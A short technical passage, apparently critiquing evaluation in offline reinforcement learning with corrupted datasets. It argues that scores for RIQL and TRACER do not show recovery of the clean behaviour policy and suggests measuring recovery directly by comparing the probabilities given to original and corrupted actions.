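The scores also can't show whether a method has recovered the clean behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Cloning the clean medium-replay logs gives an average score of 23.8, so a method that recovered $\pi_b$ and followed it would score about 24. RIQL and TRACER score around 60 with one corrupted element because they favour the better actions in the log, which doesn't require an estimate of the clean action frequencies. A method could even raise its score by moving further from $\pi_b$.

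The researchers have the original logs, so they could use the benchmark to measure recovery directly. For TRACER, they could compare the probabilities that the action model gives to the original and false actions in each corrupted record. If the false actions received more probability, the model would have learned the corruption, regardless of the policy's return.
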